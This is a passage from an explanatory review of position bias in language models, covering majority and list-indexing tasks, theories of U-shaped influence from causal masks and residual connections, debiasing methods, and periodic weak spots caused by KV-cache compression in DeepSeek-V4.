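The measure may be part of the reason. It takes absolute values, so it shows how sensitive the score is to an item but not which label the item supports. It also estimates the effect of tiny changes to one prompt, so it may be inaccurate for a larger change, such as replacing the item. *TracLLM* (2025), which compares ways to trace a model's output to parts of a long prompt, notes that gradients can be very noisy. Averaging over many orders, as Chen and colleagues did, reduces random noise but not a systematic error in the method.

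A more direct test would replace one item with another that has the opposite label and record the change in $S$. Repeating this at many positions would show how much each position contributes to the decision. The test would also work for open models that write out their reasoning. This would help because none of the three attribution models is among the four with readable traces, so the current results don't show, for any single model, whether the items mentioned in its trace are also the ones that affect its answer.

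### Prompts that ask for every item

Chen and colleagues tried three changes to the prompt to discourage shortcuts, testing them with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Qwen3-4B-Instruct and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The first added a hint that the majority can't be determined reliably from a sample and that the answer should rest on all the items. The second also suggested counting the labels in batches and adding up the batch totals. In the third, called self-prompting, the model first wrote its own instructions without seeing the items and then received those instructions together with the list.

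None of the three consistently improved accuracy, and every combination of model and prompt still had a gap of at least 42.6 points. The results for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B also show how the prompts interacted with the token limit:

| Prompt | Accuracy, 20K | Gap, 20K | Accuracy, 100K | Gap, 100K | Traces with every item, 100K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.5 | 61.7 | 74.2 | 50.0 | 117 of 267 |
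| Hint | 75.6 | 63.9 | 73.7 | 53.3 | 112 of 270 |
| Suggested strategy | 75.2 | 62.7 | 75.8 | 56.7 | 119 of 268 |
| Self-prompting | 64.7 | 74.1 | 68.9 | 46.7 | 56 of 270 |

*Accuracy in percent and gaps in percentage points, for valid outputs with limits of 20,000 and 100,000 tokens, from Chen and colleagues.*

Asking the model to process every item hardly changed how many items appeared in the traces. With a limit of 100,000 tokens, 44% of the valid traces mentioned every item under the standard prompt, compared with 41% with the hint and 44% with the suggested strategy. Raising the token limit had a much greater effect. Under the standard prompt with a limit of 20,000 tokens, only 10% of the valid traces mentioned every item.

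Self-prompting probably did worse because of the instructions the model wrote for itself. With the smaller limit, the model told itself in all 270 of them to give only the final answer and not to write intermediate calculations, labels or explanations. This removed the written record that might have helped it keep count.

With 100,000 tokens, self-prompting had the smallest gap of the four prompts but also the lowest accuracy. A smaller gap isn't necessarily an improvement, because a gap can shrink when accuracy on the best order falls. With about 30 runs per order, a difference of a few points between two gaps could also easily be due to chance.

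The three prompts show that telling a model to consider everything is not enough to make it do so. Different wording might still solve the problem, since none of the prompts required the model to write down a label for each item.

A more reliable approach is to have a program count the labels instead of the model, because their order then can't affect the total. *Recursive Language Models* (2025) describes a system in which a model writes code that calls a model on each part of a long input. For one Oolong question, the system classified every line in a separate call, at a total cost of $0.38.

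In *Mergeable Model-Side Aggregation States for Long-Context Language Models*, Song, Yin and colleagues (2026) instead keep the running total alongside the model. While the model reads, a separate component identifies relevant records and updates a small, fixed-size summary, mainly to estimate how many different items have occurred. Each update keeps the larger of two numbers, so the same records give the same summary in any order. On 1,200 Oolong tasks, the method reached 91.1% accuracy with a Qwen model and 99.3% with a Gemma model. However, the guarantee covers only the summary, so the final number would still depend on position if the component missed more records in the middle of the text.

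If the whole list has to go into one prompt, shuffling it first keeps the original order from deciding the answer, although the model still reads no more of the list. For the hypothetical model that reads only 200 items, shuffling a list with the majority label last raises the chance of a correct answer from zero to about 92%. Taking a majority vote over three separate shuffles raises it to about 98%.

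## Naming an item by its place in a list

Many ordinary requests depend on the order of items in a list. A user might ask a model to delete the second-to-last step of a recipe or correct the fourth row of a table. *The Position Curse* tests whether models can name an item by its position in lists of 5, 10 and 20 letters or words. Models that can find one fact among hundreds of thousands of tokens often failed when the item was near the end of the list.

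### Two questions and four ways to count

The researchers asked two kinds of question. One gives a position and asks for the item, and the other gives an item and asks for its position. Both use an offset $n$, a number of places counted forward or backward from an anchor, which is either an end of the list or another item. If $S[i]$ is the $i$-th of $L$ items and the anchor item is at position $r$, the four ways of counting lead to

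$$S[n], \qquad S[L-n+1], \qquad S[r+n], \qquad S[r-n]$$

For the six letters K, D, R, M, B, T, the questions could be:

| Counting | From position to item | Answer | From item to position | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward from the start | Which letter is 2nd from the start? | D | What is D's place from the start? | 2 |
| Backward from the end | Which letter is 2nd from the end? | B | What is B's place from the end? | 2 |
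| Forward from an item | Which letter is two places after D? | M | How many places after D is M? | 2 |
| Backward from an item | Which letter is three places before B? | D | How many places before B is D? | 3 |

Each prompt began with three solved examples to show whether to count from 0 or 1. Unless stated otherwise, the models had to answer without writing out any reasoning first.

### Forward and backward accuracy

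With 20 items, the Qwen3.5 model with 9 billion parameters correctly named the item at a given position 83.9% of the time when counting from the start and 16.1% when counting from the end. The version with 2 billion parameters scored 22.9% and 5.8%. Picking an item at random would be right 5% of the time, so the smaller model's accuracy when counting from the end was close to chance.

This gap comes from how the question describes an item's place in the list, so it isn't strictly a position effect. In a list of 20, the third item from the end is also the eighteenth from the start. Averaged over all the offsets, the two questions cover the same places. The larger model could therefore evidently read most of the items, but it failed when their places were described from the other end of the list.

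The larger model counted short lists without error, so it could in principle have subtracted the offset from the list's length and looked up the item at that position from the start. That procedure would have been right about 84% of the time. The model scored 16.1%, which suggests that it doesn't combine these steps when it has to answer immediately.

*The Position Curse* offers a tentative explanation. A model that reads from left to right can record each item's position from the start of the list as it reads, but the position from the end depends on text that comes later. The model would have to calculate that position afterwards by subtraction, and it may rely on shortcuts instead. Stating the list's length in the question would be a simple way to test part of this explanation, since the model would need one fewer step.

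The errors also look more like the result of shortcuts than of miscounting. With ten letters, the 4-billion-parameter model's answers to forward questions clustered around the correct position, while its answers to backward questions fell on the same few positions regardless of the offset. In two larger Qwen3.6 models, backward accuracy was lowest for items in the middle of the list, so accuracy can dip in the middle even with only 20 items.

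The 9-billion-parameter model also did poorly when asked how far apart two items were in a list of 20, answering correctly only 15.2% of the time. Always answering "1" would score 10% if every pair came up equally often, because 19 of the 190 pairs are neighbours. Other model families did better on these questions, so size alone doesn't determine the result.

Backward accuracy was also lower than forward accuracy in the Gemma 4, Llama 3.2 and Ministral 3 models, and in the commercial models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in *CogBattery*, which asked 54 open models to repeat a row of digits forward or backward while the digits stayed visible in the prompt. The models' accuracy was 41.9 points lower backward than forward. The gap was 4.7 points for people, who had to remember the digits. The models reversed three digits correctly only 61.1% of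 the time. Some of the models have fewer than a billion parameters, so the average is a poor guide to the strongest ones.

### Claude Opus 4.6 and a short piece of code

The best-known examples in *The Position Curse* come from Claude Opus 4.6, then the model behind Anthropic's programming agent. The model misidentified the second-to-last of four letters 27% of the time. It was also wrong "most of the time" when asked for the second-to-last branch of a short Python conditional, though the paper gives no exact rate.

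The abstract describes this code as two lines long, but the prompt contains two branches spread over four lines. One returns "OK" for status 200 and the other returns "Not Found" for status 404. The correct answer was the first branch.

I find the letter result more convincing because its question doesn't have the ambiguity of the code question. People rarely call the first of two branches the second-to-last, and a model that took "branch" to mean "line" could return the third line, which is the second-to-last line of the code. In both prompts, the researchers told the model to give only the answer, and they turned reasoning off when they used the programming interface, so neither result shows how often the model would fail if it could write out the list first.

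*Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) reports that the same model scored 76% with a million tokens on the version of MRCR with eight identical requests. MRCR also asks for an item by its place, so success on such questions is possible even with a very long prompt. Scores have since risen sharply. GPT-5.4 scored 36.6% with prompts of 512,000 to a million tokens, while Willison reports a near-perfect score for GPT-6 Astra. But MRCR doesn't systematically compare forward and backward counting, so the improvement doesn't show whether the newest models are still worse at counting backward. The newest models tested in *The Position Curse*, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, date from spring 2026.

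### What reasoning adds

The researchers repeated the test on four Qwen models, allowing each up to 256 tokens of reasoning. The two smaller models, with 2 and 4 billion parameters, gained nothing or got slightly worse. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B improved from 63% to 94%, averaged over both kinds of question and both directions, forward from the start of the list and backward from the end. Most of the gain came from backward questions. Even if it answered every forward question correctly, it must have got about 88% of the backward questions right to average 94%.

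A limit of 256 tokens leaves a model little room to restate the question, list 20 letters and check its count. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* allowed 4,096. In one of its tests, the model had to give the $k$-th of ten records, each with a city and a score, scattered through a text of about 10,000 tokens. The paper reports that reasoning raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 13.0% to 97.7% and Gemma-4-E4B's from 26.3% to 78.0%. The models and tasks differ, and this test required only forward counting, but the results suggest that the short limit may have lowered the smaller models' accuracy.

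These models found the $k$-th record by writing out the records in order. A model's attention is divided into units called heads, and some of these pointed to the next record. When the researchers disabled the 128 heads in Qwen3-8B that did this most, the model named the next record correctly 10.9% of the time, compared with 98.1% when they disabled the same number of other heads. Reasoning thus replaces a single search by position with a series of searches by content, plus a count. Each search can fail, which may be why Gemma-4-E4B's accuracy was generally lower for later records.

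### Training on positions

*The Position Curse* tested whether training could repair the weakness, using about 70,000 examples from lists, lines of code and ordinary conversations, weighted toward backward and relative questions. The training used LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Accuracy rose in all four model families. Training all the weights helped less consistently, but those runs used only a fifth of the data, so the comparison is weak evidence about which method is better.

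The gain carried over to PyIndex, a test in which the model gives the value of a Python expression that picks an element from a list:

| Type of expression | Example | Before training | After LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | `xs[k]` | 93 | 99 |
| Backward | `xs[-k]` | 17 | 71 |
| Chained | `sorted(xs)[k]` | 23 | 72 |
| Computed position | `xs[a+b]` | 22 | 68 |
| Nested | `xs[xs[k]]` | 6 | 44 |
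| Average | | 32.2 | 70.8 |

*Accuracy of Qwen3.5-4B on PyIndex, in percent.*

The improvement on backward expressions is far too large to be chance. The evidence is weaker for the largest model tested, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, whose average rose from 43.8% to 52.6%. The paper describes 100 questions, which would give that difference a standard error of about 7 points if the two sets of answers were independent. There may have been more than 100 answers, since 100 answers marked right or wrong can't average 43.8%. PyIndex is also close to the training material, which included lines of code, so the results don't show whether the gain extends to long documents or whole programs.

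Results from small models trained from scratch suggest that the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all language models, can learn such tasks. *Retrievit* (2026) reports that transformers trained to give an element's position in a sequence learned to do so faster than the other architectures tested, and almost at once for every position. The experiment doesn't show whether counting from the end would be as easy to learn. Ordinary training text may contain too few questions of this kind for language models to learn the task well.

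### Access to content and knowledge of place

A model can find the right item in a list but give the wrong position for it. *LongReasonArena* (2025) describes a task in which a model must find two numbers in an array and report their positions. In most errors on short arrays, the model found the right values but gave the wrong positions. In one example, it assigned the value at position 76 to position 75. In longer arrays, it increasingly got the values wrong as well.

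Measurements inside models show a similar difference. Enouen and Galhotra (2026), in *Shifting Mechanisms*, gave small models lists of 20 boxes, each paired with an object. They then trained simple classifiers, called probes, to identify each box's object and its place in the list from the models' internal states. The probes identified the object about 99% of the time and the place 83% to 95% of the time, depending on the model's design. The internal states therefore contained information about place, but a probe can't show whether the model uses that information in its answer.

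A model can answer ordinary questions correctly even when it locates items by place imprecisely. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) found that models retrieve an item partly by its place and partly by its content. For items in the middle of a list, the signal for place was diffuse and often pointed to neighbouring items, but the content-based signals kept the answer accurate. The question "Which box holds the hat?" gives the model content to match, whereas "What is in the ninth box?" gives it only a place, unless the boxes have printed numbers.

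Printed numbers make a large difference because the model can search for an item's number instead of working out its place in the list. The poor results on unnumbered letters therefore don't directly apply to the numbered reviews in the counting and majority experiments. They also don't explain why models lost accuracy when listing texts by class, since those models had no trouble with the numbers. A request for "the last three reviews" is still risky, but a program can convert it into item numbers before passing it to the model.

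Numbers are less helpful when the model has to work them out or keep them up to date. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of eleven programming agents, advises developers to have models identify code by quoting it exactly, because models "drift on line numbers". Character positions are even harder. In *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026), eight open models had to copy the text between two character positions in a document of a few hundred words, and the best was right 6.75% of the time. Most tokens in English text contain several characters, which the model doesn't receive separately, so this test probably overstates how badly models locate whole items.

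Errors of place can also distort a position curve. Suppose a model judges reviews perfectly but skips the twelfth of forty, then writes each later verdict one line too early and leaves the last line empty. If positive and negative reviews are equally common and in random order, about half of the misplaced verdicts will be right by luck:

$$\frac{11 + 28 \times 0.5}{40} = 62.5\%$$

The model judged 39 of the 40 reviews correctly, but when its answers are scored by line, accuracy is 100% on the first eleven lines and about 50% on the next 28, which looks like a strong primacy effect. Kutomanov's replacement task produced a similar problem whenever the model lost its place. A researcher can check whether verdicts have shifted to the wrong lines by comparing each one with the correct labels of the neighbouring reviews. Having the model copy the first few words of each review next to its verdict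 prevents much of the confusion.

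## Why transformers treat positions unequally

An item's position can affect how much it contributes to the answer, even when the model can find the item by its content. Some researchers attribute this to the transformer's architecture, which gives certain positions more influence even before training. Others think models favor the start and end of a text because of what their training tasks require.

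### How position enters the computation

A transformer stores a list of numbers for every token, called its representation, and updates these lists in a series of layers. Tokens exchange information only through attention. In each attention layer, the model computes a score $z_{ij}$ for the relevance of token $j$ to token $i$, and a function called softmax turns the scores into weights:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(z_{ij})}{\sum_{k \le i} \exp(z_{ik})}$$

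Token $i$ then receives a weighted average of information from itself and the tokens before it. The weights are all positive and add up to 1.

The sum stops at $k = i$ because the causal mask lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Language models learn by predicting the next token. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) explains that the mask blocks access to later tokens during this training, but also creates a bias that the text itself doesn't have.

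Without a mask or other position information, attention would treat a text as an unordered collection of words. Most models use both a mask and a position encoding. ALiBi, one such encoding, subtracts $m(i-j)$ from each attention score, where $i-j$ is the distance between the two tokens and $m$ is a positive constant, so a token's weight shrinks with distance. RoPE instead rotates the query and key vectors used to compute each score by angles proportional to their tokens' positions, which makes the score depend on the distance between the tokens. RoPE can also favor nearby tokens, but much more weakly than ALiBi.

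Residual connections also matter because they add a layer's output to each token's existing representation instead of replacing it, so part of the original information passes through unchanged.

Many models also develop attention sinks, which are tokens at the start of the prompt that receive a large share of the attention even when they carry little meaning. A common explanation is that softmax makes the attention weights add up to 1, so the weight has to go somewhere even when no token is relevant. Replacing softmax with a function that allows weights of zero reduces the sinks.

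### How early tokens gain influence

Suppose a prompt has four tokens, and each token spreads its attention evenly over itself and all earlier ones. After one layer, the fourth token is an equal mixture of all four. In the second layer, it averages the four representations again, but the second token is now half made up of the first, and the third token is one-third made up of it. The first token's share of the fourth is therefore

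$$\frac{1}{4}\left(1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \frac{1}{4}\right) \approx 0.52$$

| Layers | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| 2 | 52.1 | 27.1 | 14.6 | 6.3 |
| 3 | 72.0 | 20.0 | 6.4 | 1.6 |

*Each token's share of the fourth token's representation, in percent, with even attention and no residual connections.*

The first token gains influence here, even though no single layer favors it, because it reaches the fourth token both directly and through the tokens in between. Each added layer creates more of these indirect routes.

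Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, proved that the same drift occurs when attention is uneven. After $t$ layers, the share of token $j$ in any later token is at most

$$C\,(1 - (j-1)\varepsilon)^t$$

where $C$ and $\varepsilon$ are positive constants. For every token except the first, this limit shrinks towards zero as layers are added. The proof assumes that the model's weights stay within certain bounds, which prevents softmax from reducing any connection to almost nothing. It covers attention alone and leaves out residual connections.

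Restricting each token to a window of nearby tokens slows the drift but doesn't stop it, because information still passes from window to window. If the first $K$ tokens can all attend to one another, the influence ends up spread across them. Earlier experiments found attention sinks in the same places, on the first token when models used windows and on all $K$ tokens when those tokens could attend to one another.

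ALiBi works against the drift. With both the causal mask and ALiBi, the influence of a token $x$ places back is roughly proportional to

$$\binom{t+x}{x} e^{-mx}$$

which is largest at about $x = t/(e^m - 1)$. With 24 layers and $m = 0.05$, the peak is about 470 tokens back. Doubling the number of layers moves it to about 940, and doubling $m$ instead moves it to about 230. This curve has one peak and no dip, so it can't by itself explain why models lose information in the middle.

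Wu and colleagues also trained small networks on sequences of eight items and labels, with the relevant item equally likely to be in any position. The networks were nevertheless more accurate when the relevant item came early, and this advantage grew with the number of layers. The architecture can therefore skew accuracy even when the training data have no positional bias.

### A U shape from residual connections

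If all influence really collapsed onto the first token, a model could hardly use the rest of its prompt. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, add residual connections to the calculation. If attention contributes a share $\lambda_t$ of the result in layer $t$, the layer mixes information according to

$$R^{(t)} = (1 - \lambda_t) I + \lambda_t A^{(t)}$$

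where $I$ leaves every token as it is. Multiplying these matrices over all the layers gives each token's total influence on the last one. With $\lambda_t = 1/2$ in the four-token example, the shares after three layers are 37.9%, 22.0%, 15.6% and 24.4%. The result is a U shape, although nothing in the example depends on the content of the text.

Researchers have proved that the causal mask shifts influence towards the start, while stronger residual connections and encodings that favor nearby tokens shift it towards the end. The proofs assume that a later token never gives more of its weight to an opening stretch of the text than an earlier token does. Real models nearly satisfy this assumption when their weights are averaged over many texts. In the models with RoPE, only 0.42% of the comparisons violated it, and by tiny amounts.

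In an infinitely deep model, influence still concentrates entirely on the first token if the sum of $\lambda_t$, attention's share in layer $t$, is infinite, but later tokens keep some influence if the sum is finite. The sum is infinite when attention contributes the same share in every layer. Real models have finitely many layers, so this result mainly explains why depth alone doesn't determine how strongly a model favors the start of the prompt.

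To test the theory, Herasimchyk and colleagues estimated $\lambda_t$ in ten trained models with 3 to 176 billion parameters and used it to predict how much each token would influence the next word. They then measured that influence with gradients, mostly on texts of 256 tokens. Influence in the predicted profile would have to move by an average of 9% of the text's length to match the measured profile. That distance was 62% when the prediction used attention alone and 60% when $\lambda_t$ was fixed at one half.

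This is good evidence that residual connections help shape the profile, but it doesn't show that the profile exists before training, because the estimates of $\lambda_t$ come from trained models. The predictions for models with RoPE also use other trained weights.

Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, avoids this problem by analyzing untrained models. Their weights are random, so the relevance scores carry no information, and attention is close to even, as in the four-token example. RoPE makes no difference at this stage, because rotating random numbers leaves them random. For a very long prompt and $H$ layers without residual connections, the influence of a token at position $x$, where 0 is the start and 1 is the end, is

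$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{(H-1)!}\left(\ln \frac{1}{x}\right)^{H-1}$$

relative to the average token. After three layers, a token 1% of the way into the prompt has 10.6 times the average influence, and a token halfway through has 0.24 times the average.

If attention contributes a share $\alpha$ in each layer, residual connections give the last token an additional share $(1-\alpha)^H$ of the influence. With $H = 24$ layers, 2,048 tokens and $\alpha = 0.1$, the last token has about 8% of all influence, and a token halfway through has a little under half the average. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the last token's share drops to about 6 in 100 million, barely more than a middle token's. A clear U therefore requires attention to contribute only a small share in each layer.

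In an untrained 24-layer Qwen2 model, Chowdhury measured a U-shaped influence profile that had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the theory's prediction. Removing RoPE barely changed the profile. The fully trained model also had a U-shaped profile, but the ratio between the highest and lowest influence was about 1,000, compared with about 100 before training.

However, the right-hand side of this U is only one token wide. In a prompt with twenty documents followed by a question, the last token belongs to the question or the formatting, so its extra influence doesn't help the twentieth document. In the trained model, the high influence at the end extended over the last 10% to 15% of the tokens. The theory can thus explain an advantage for the first documents before training, but the advantage for the last ones must depend on something that develops later.

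Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026) report an apparently opposite pattern in *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*. They measured how much each position contributed to the prediction at each layer of four trained models, mostly using ten-word windows. Contributions from the end of the window grew with depth, while those from the start peaked in the early layers.

I don't think this contradicts the structural theories, which concern the influence of the original input tokens. Rahimi and colleagues instead measured the importance of a position's representation at a given layer, and in late layers the last position's representation already contains information from earlier tokens.

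### A U shape from training

Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Lost in the Middle: An Emergent Property from Information Retrieval Demands in LLMs*, argue that the curve is an adaptation to the tasks models train on. Some tasks need information from anywhere in a text, and others need mainly the most recent part. Their experiments used tasks from memory research.

Researchers trained GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Large and a Llama model with about 1 billion parameters from scratch on lists of 64 random nouns. In the free recall task, the model had to repeat the whole list in any order. In the running span task, it had to repeat only the last one to seven words. A combined task required both.

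With free recall, all three models repeated almost every word correctly but tended to begin with the first words of the list. With running span, which asked only for the last words, they did best on those. With the combined task, both GPT-2 models had a U-shaped accuracy curve. The Llama model still recalled nearly everything, but it began from either end of the list.

In a second task, closer to ordinary language modeling, the model saw part of a list of symbols again and had to fill in the symbols that came next. Accuracy was close to perfect when the training questions were drawn evenly from the whole list, or mostly from its end. When training combined the two kinds of questions, the U-shaped accuracy curve returned, though it was much weaker in the Llama model.

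Architecture also matters in this account. A recurrent network, which reads a list one word at a time, favored the start of the list after training on free recall. T5, which reads the input in both directions, recalled all positions about equally well and was about equally likely to begin its recall at any of them. Unlike GPT-2, T5 has no causal mask on its input, which suggests that the mask contributes to GPT-2's unequal recall. But the two models also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the mask's effect.

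Salvatore and colleagues then disrupted whole attention layers in which the first token received more than 80% of the attention on average. Free recall accuracy fell, most for the first word, and the GPT-2 models' accuracy curves lost their U shape on the combined task. Accuracy on running span did not change significantly. Disrupting whole layers may also remove functions unrelated to the sinks. In a more selective test, disrupting attention to the first token hurt recall of the entire list, while disrupting attention to other positions had only a local effect. Sinks therefore seem to help these models recall long lists as well as favor the start.

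### Predictions that separate the two accounts

In both accounts, the causal mask contributes to the advantage of early items. The accounts differ most clearly on what should happen to the accuracy curve when the training changes but the architecture doesn't. The curve should stay the same if the architecture alone determines it, but change if it is determined by training demands.

The evidence here favors training as the cause. Wu and colleagues trained two-layer networks on data in which the relevant item was always first or last. The networks with a position encoding became more accurate on items at the start and end of the input than on items in the middle. This pattern didn't appear when the relevant item could be anywhere in the input, or when the training data had the other position biases they tried. Without a position encoding, networks could use the causal mask to learn the advantage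 at the start, but not the one at the end.

Training also changes how performance varies with position in large models. *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026) followed the Hunyuan-A13B model through additional training on long texts. In prompts of 16,000 to 64,000 tokens, the model was initially worst at predicting answers located 30% to 80% of the way through. This weakness shrank considerably with more training, although the architecture stayed the same.

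Diffusion language models allow the opposite test, in which the architecture changes. They fill in all the words of a response over several rounds instead of writing from left to right, and each word can attend to the words both before and after it. Because these models have no causal mask, the structural theories predict that they lack the advantage a mask gives to early text, though a position encoding could still favor text near the response.

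Xiong, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Prefilling-dLLM*, tested the diffusion model Dream-7B by placing the relevant document at ten different depths. With up to 4,000 tokens, accuracy was perfect at every position. With 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, accuracy rose as the document moved closer to the response, with no advantage at the start. Attention from the response also fell quickly with distance.

This fits the structural prediction, but the evidence is limited. Each position had only 30 test cases, so a perfect score is compatible with a true accuracy of about 90%. The model had been trained on texts of only 2,000 tokens, and the bias appeared only in prompts at least four times that long, so limited training on long texts could partly explain it.

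Large models are harder to explain with theories that infer accuracy directly from influence. More layers should give the start of the prompt more influence, and larger models usually have more layers. Qwen2.5, for example, has 28 layers in its 7-billion-parameter version and 80 in its 72-billion-parameter version. Yet Li and colleagues found smaller accuracy gaps between positions in larger models, and almost none in English. Either something in these models compensates for the unequal influence, or influence affects the answer less than the theories suggest.

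### Influence and correct answers

Herasimchyk and colleagues, like Chowdhury, measured how much a small change to a token would affect the output, not whether models answered questions correctly. An untrained model can have a perfect U by this measure even though it can't answer anything.

A trained model could give positions unequal influence and still answer correctly. Suppose a document's effect on the answer is the model's rating of its relevance multiplied by a weight for its position, and the middle has half the weight of the start. Suppose also that the right document is in the middle and a distractor is at the start. If the model rates the right document as 20 times as relevant as the distractor, the right document has 10 times the effect. If the model rates it as only 1.5 times as relevant, the distractor has the greater effect. A model that recognizes relevance better would therefore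 have a flatter accuracy curve with the same position weights.

In a majority task, no item is more relevant than another, so nothing offsets the position weights. If 1,100 majority items are in the middle at half weight, they count as 550 and are outweighed by 900 minority items at full weight. This would explain why recent models' accuracy can barely vary with position when one document matters, yet still vary widely when every item counts. Researchers could test this hypothesis by changing the influence of certain positions inside a model and checking whether accuracy on both kinds of task changes as predicted. Herasimchyk and colleagues did the first half of this test by strengthening and weakening attention in six models. The influence of early and late tokens moved in the predicted direction in all 24 comparisons.

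### What happens when researchers correct the bias

In *Found in the Middle*, Hsieh, Chuang and colleagues (2024) found that models gave more attention to the start and end of a prompt, regardless of relevance. They adjusted the attention to remove this bias and outperformed existing methods by up to 15 percentage points on tasks with retrieved documents. The improvement is evidence that biased attention caused some of the errors in models of that time.

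Attention sorting, which Peysakhovich and Lerer introduced in 2023, measures how much attention each document receives when the model begins its answer, then moves the documents with the most attention to the end. Repeating this several times improves accuracy but takes more computation. *Position Bias Correction Is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting* (Tang, Hu and colleagues, June 2026) reports that a single round is not enough, even after correcting the attention for position. An automated research system designed and ran the experiments and wrote the paper.

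The system estimated the bias from the documents that received little attention, on the assumption that they were mostly irrelevant. It then subtracted the bias from the attention scores or divided the scores by it.

| Method | LLaMA-2-7B-32K | YaRN-Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No sorting | 72.8 | 35.8 |
| One round | 94.8 | 47.2 |
| One round, corrected for position | 94.8 | 55.8 |
| Five rounds | 95.5 | 70.7 |

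*Accuracy in percent on 600 questions with prompts of about 28,000 tokens, from Tang and colleagues.*

The correction could do little for the first model, because one ordinary round already moved the right document almost to the end. For the second model, it closed 37% of the gap between one round and five. That figure may be too high, because the settings were chosen on the same questions used to measure it.

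The paper concludes that repeated sorting helps by doing more than correcting for position. That may be true, but the correction was only an estimate, and a poor estimate would also leave a gap. Repeated sorting could correct for position better, because each round moves the right document closer to the end, where it receives more attention in the next round.

A model can also be built so that the order of items can't affect its output. *Set-LLM* (Egressy and Stühmer, 2025) modifies existing models so that all the options in a multiple-choice question start at the same position number and can't attend to one another. The words within each option keep their order. This guarantees that reordering the options doesn't change the output, apart from rounding errors, which disappeared at higher numerical precision.

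Their intermediate versions show which parts of the model cause the order effect:

| Attention within the question | Position numbers | Average over orders | Correct in every order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal mask | Ordinary | 55.2 | 23.7 |
| Causal mask | None | 35.7 | 14.8 |
| Both directions | Ordinary | 57.6 | 27.5 |
| Both directions | None | 32.1 | 32.1 |
| Both directions | Shared by the options | 51.3 | 51.3 |
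| Both directions, options kept apart | Shared by the options | 57.8 | 57.8 |

*Accuracy in percent of versions of Gemma 2B on the ARC-Challenge science questions, from Egressy and Stühmer. All versions received further training on the task.*

Removing only the causal mask or only the position numbers leaves a large gap between the two columns, so either one alone can make answers depend on order. The gap disappears only when neither the mask nor the position numbers encode the order of the options. Removing all position numbers also lowers accuracy sharply, because the model loses information about word order within each option.

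After additional general training, the full design reached an average accuracy of 65.0% here, compared with 56.3% for an ordinary model with the same training. But multiple-choice options are short, and a model can judge many of them separately. It is less clear how well the design would work for long documents that refer to one another, because the model can't combine information from different documents until it reaches the text that follows them.

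### Periodic weak spots in DeepSeek-V4

Some recent models have a position effect too fine-grained to show up in a U-shaped curve or a comparison of start, middle and end. In *Periodic Weak Spots*, Zhu, Yi and colleagues (2026) found that DeepSeek-V4's ability to retrieve a fact can change when the fact moves by a single token.

As a model reads a prompt, it stores information about each token in the KV cache for later use. To save memory, DeepSeek-V4 combines neighboring tokens into summaries, starting a new summary every four tokens. A token's phase is its place in this four-token cycle. The model makes the summaries before it reaches the question, so they can't be tailored to it.

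The researchers, most of them at ByteDance, gave the models prompts of 128,000 tokens containing about 16,000 key-value pairs, then asked for the value of a key near the middle. Although they kept the average position the same for every phase, the base models' accuracy differed by up to 40.2 percentage points between phases. Further training raised accuracy and narrowed the gaps, but they remained large. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which starts a new summary every two tokens, had the smallest gap.

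The effect also appeared in code. A DeepSeek-V4 model had to complete a number format, and the surrounding code showed that the right answer was "8", not "32". The researchers put a decorative comment before the code and lengthened the comment one token at a time. The model's preferred answer switched every two tokens, and the pattern repeated every four.

To find out whether the summaries caused this, Zhu and colleagues trained small models that differed mainly in whether and how they compressed the cache. Every compressed model had weak spots that recurred at the same interval as the summaries. The gaps reached 78 points, compared with at most 6.1 points without compression. Average accuracy could hide these weak spots almost completely. One compressed model nearly matched its uncompressed counterpart on average, but its accuracy at its worst phase was 9.9%, compared with 58.4% for the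 uncompressed model.

One possible reason is that a key and its value can end up in different summaries. This can't be the full explanation, because in one model accuracy varied by more than 50 points among phases where both were in the same summary. Some of that model's attention heads had learned to preserve mainly the early, middle or late tokens of each group. Disabling one of these heads lowered accuracy mostly at the phases it favored. In five models with strong preferences of this kind, shifting the learned preferences by one to three places largely shifted the accuracy pattern by the same amount.

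A mathematical analysis suggests why such preferences develop. If a head blends several tokens equally, the summary matches a later question about any one of them less well. In a simplified model, each head works better if it preserves one token clearly and loses the others, and training leads it to preserve the same position in every group. If there are fewer heads than tokens in a group, no head clearly preserves some of the positions. Learned preferences aren't the only cause of weak positions, since models that simply averaged the tokens also had them at regular intervals.

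Compression creates the groups, and training influences which places within them are hard to retrieve. The effect probably averages out in ordinary document tests, where answers fall at many places within the groups. This may be why DeepSeek-V4 showed only a small gap in the English twenty-document test. A researcher who tests only a few fixed prompts could mistake the effect of shifting an item within its group for the effect of moving it from the start of the prompt to the middle. Running each prompt with zero, one, two and three filler tokens at the beginning would separate the two effects.
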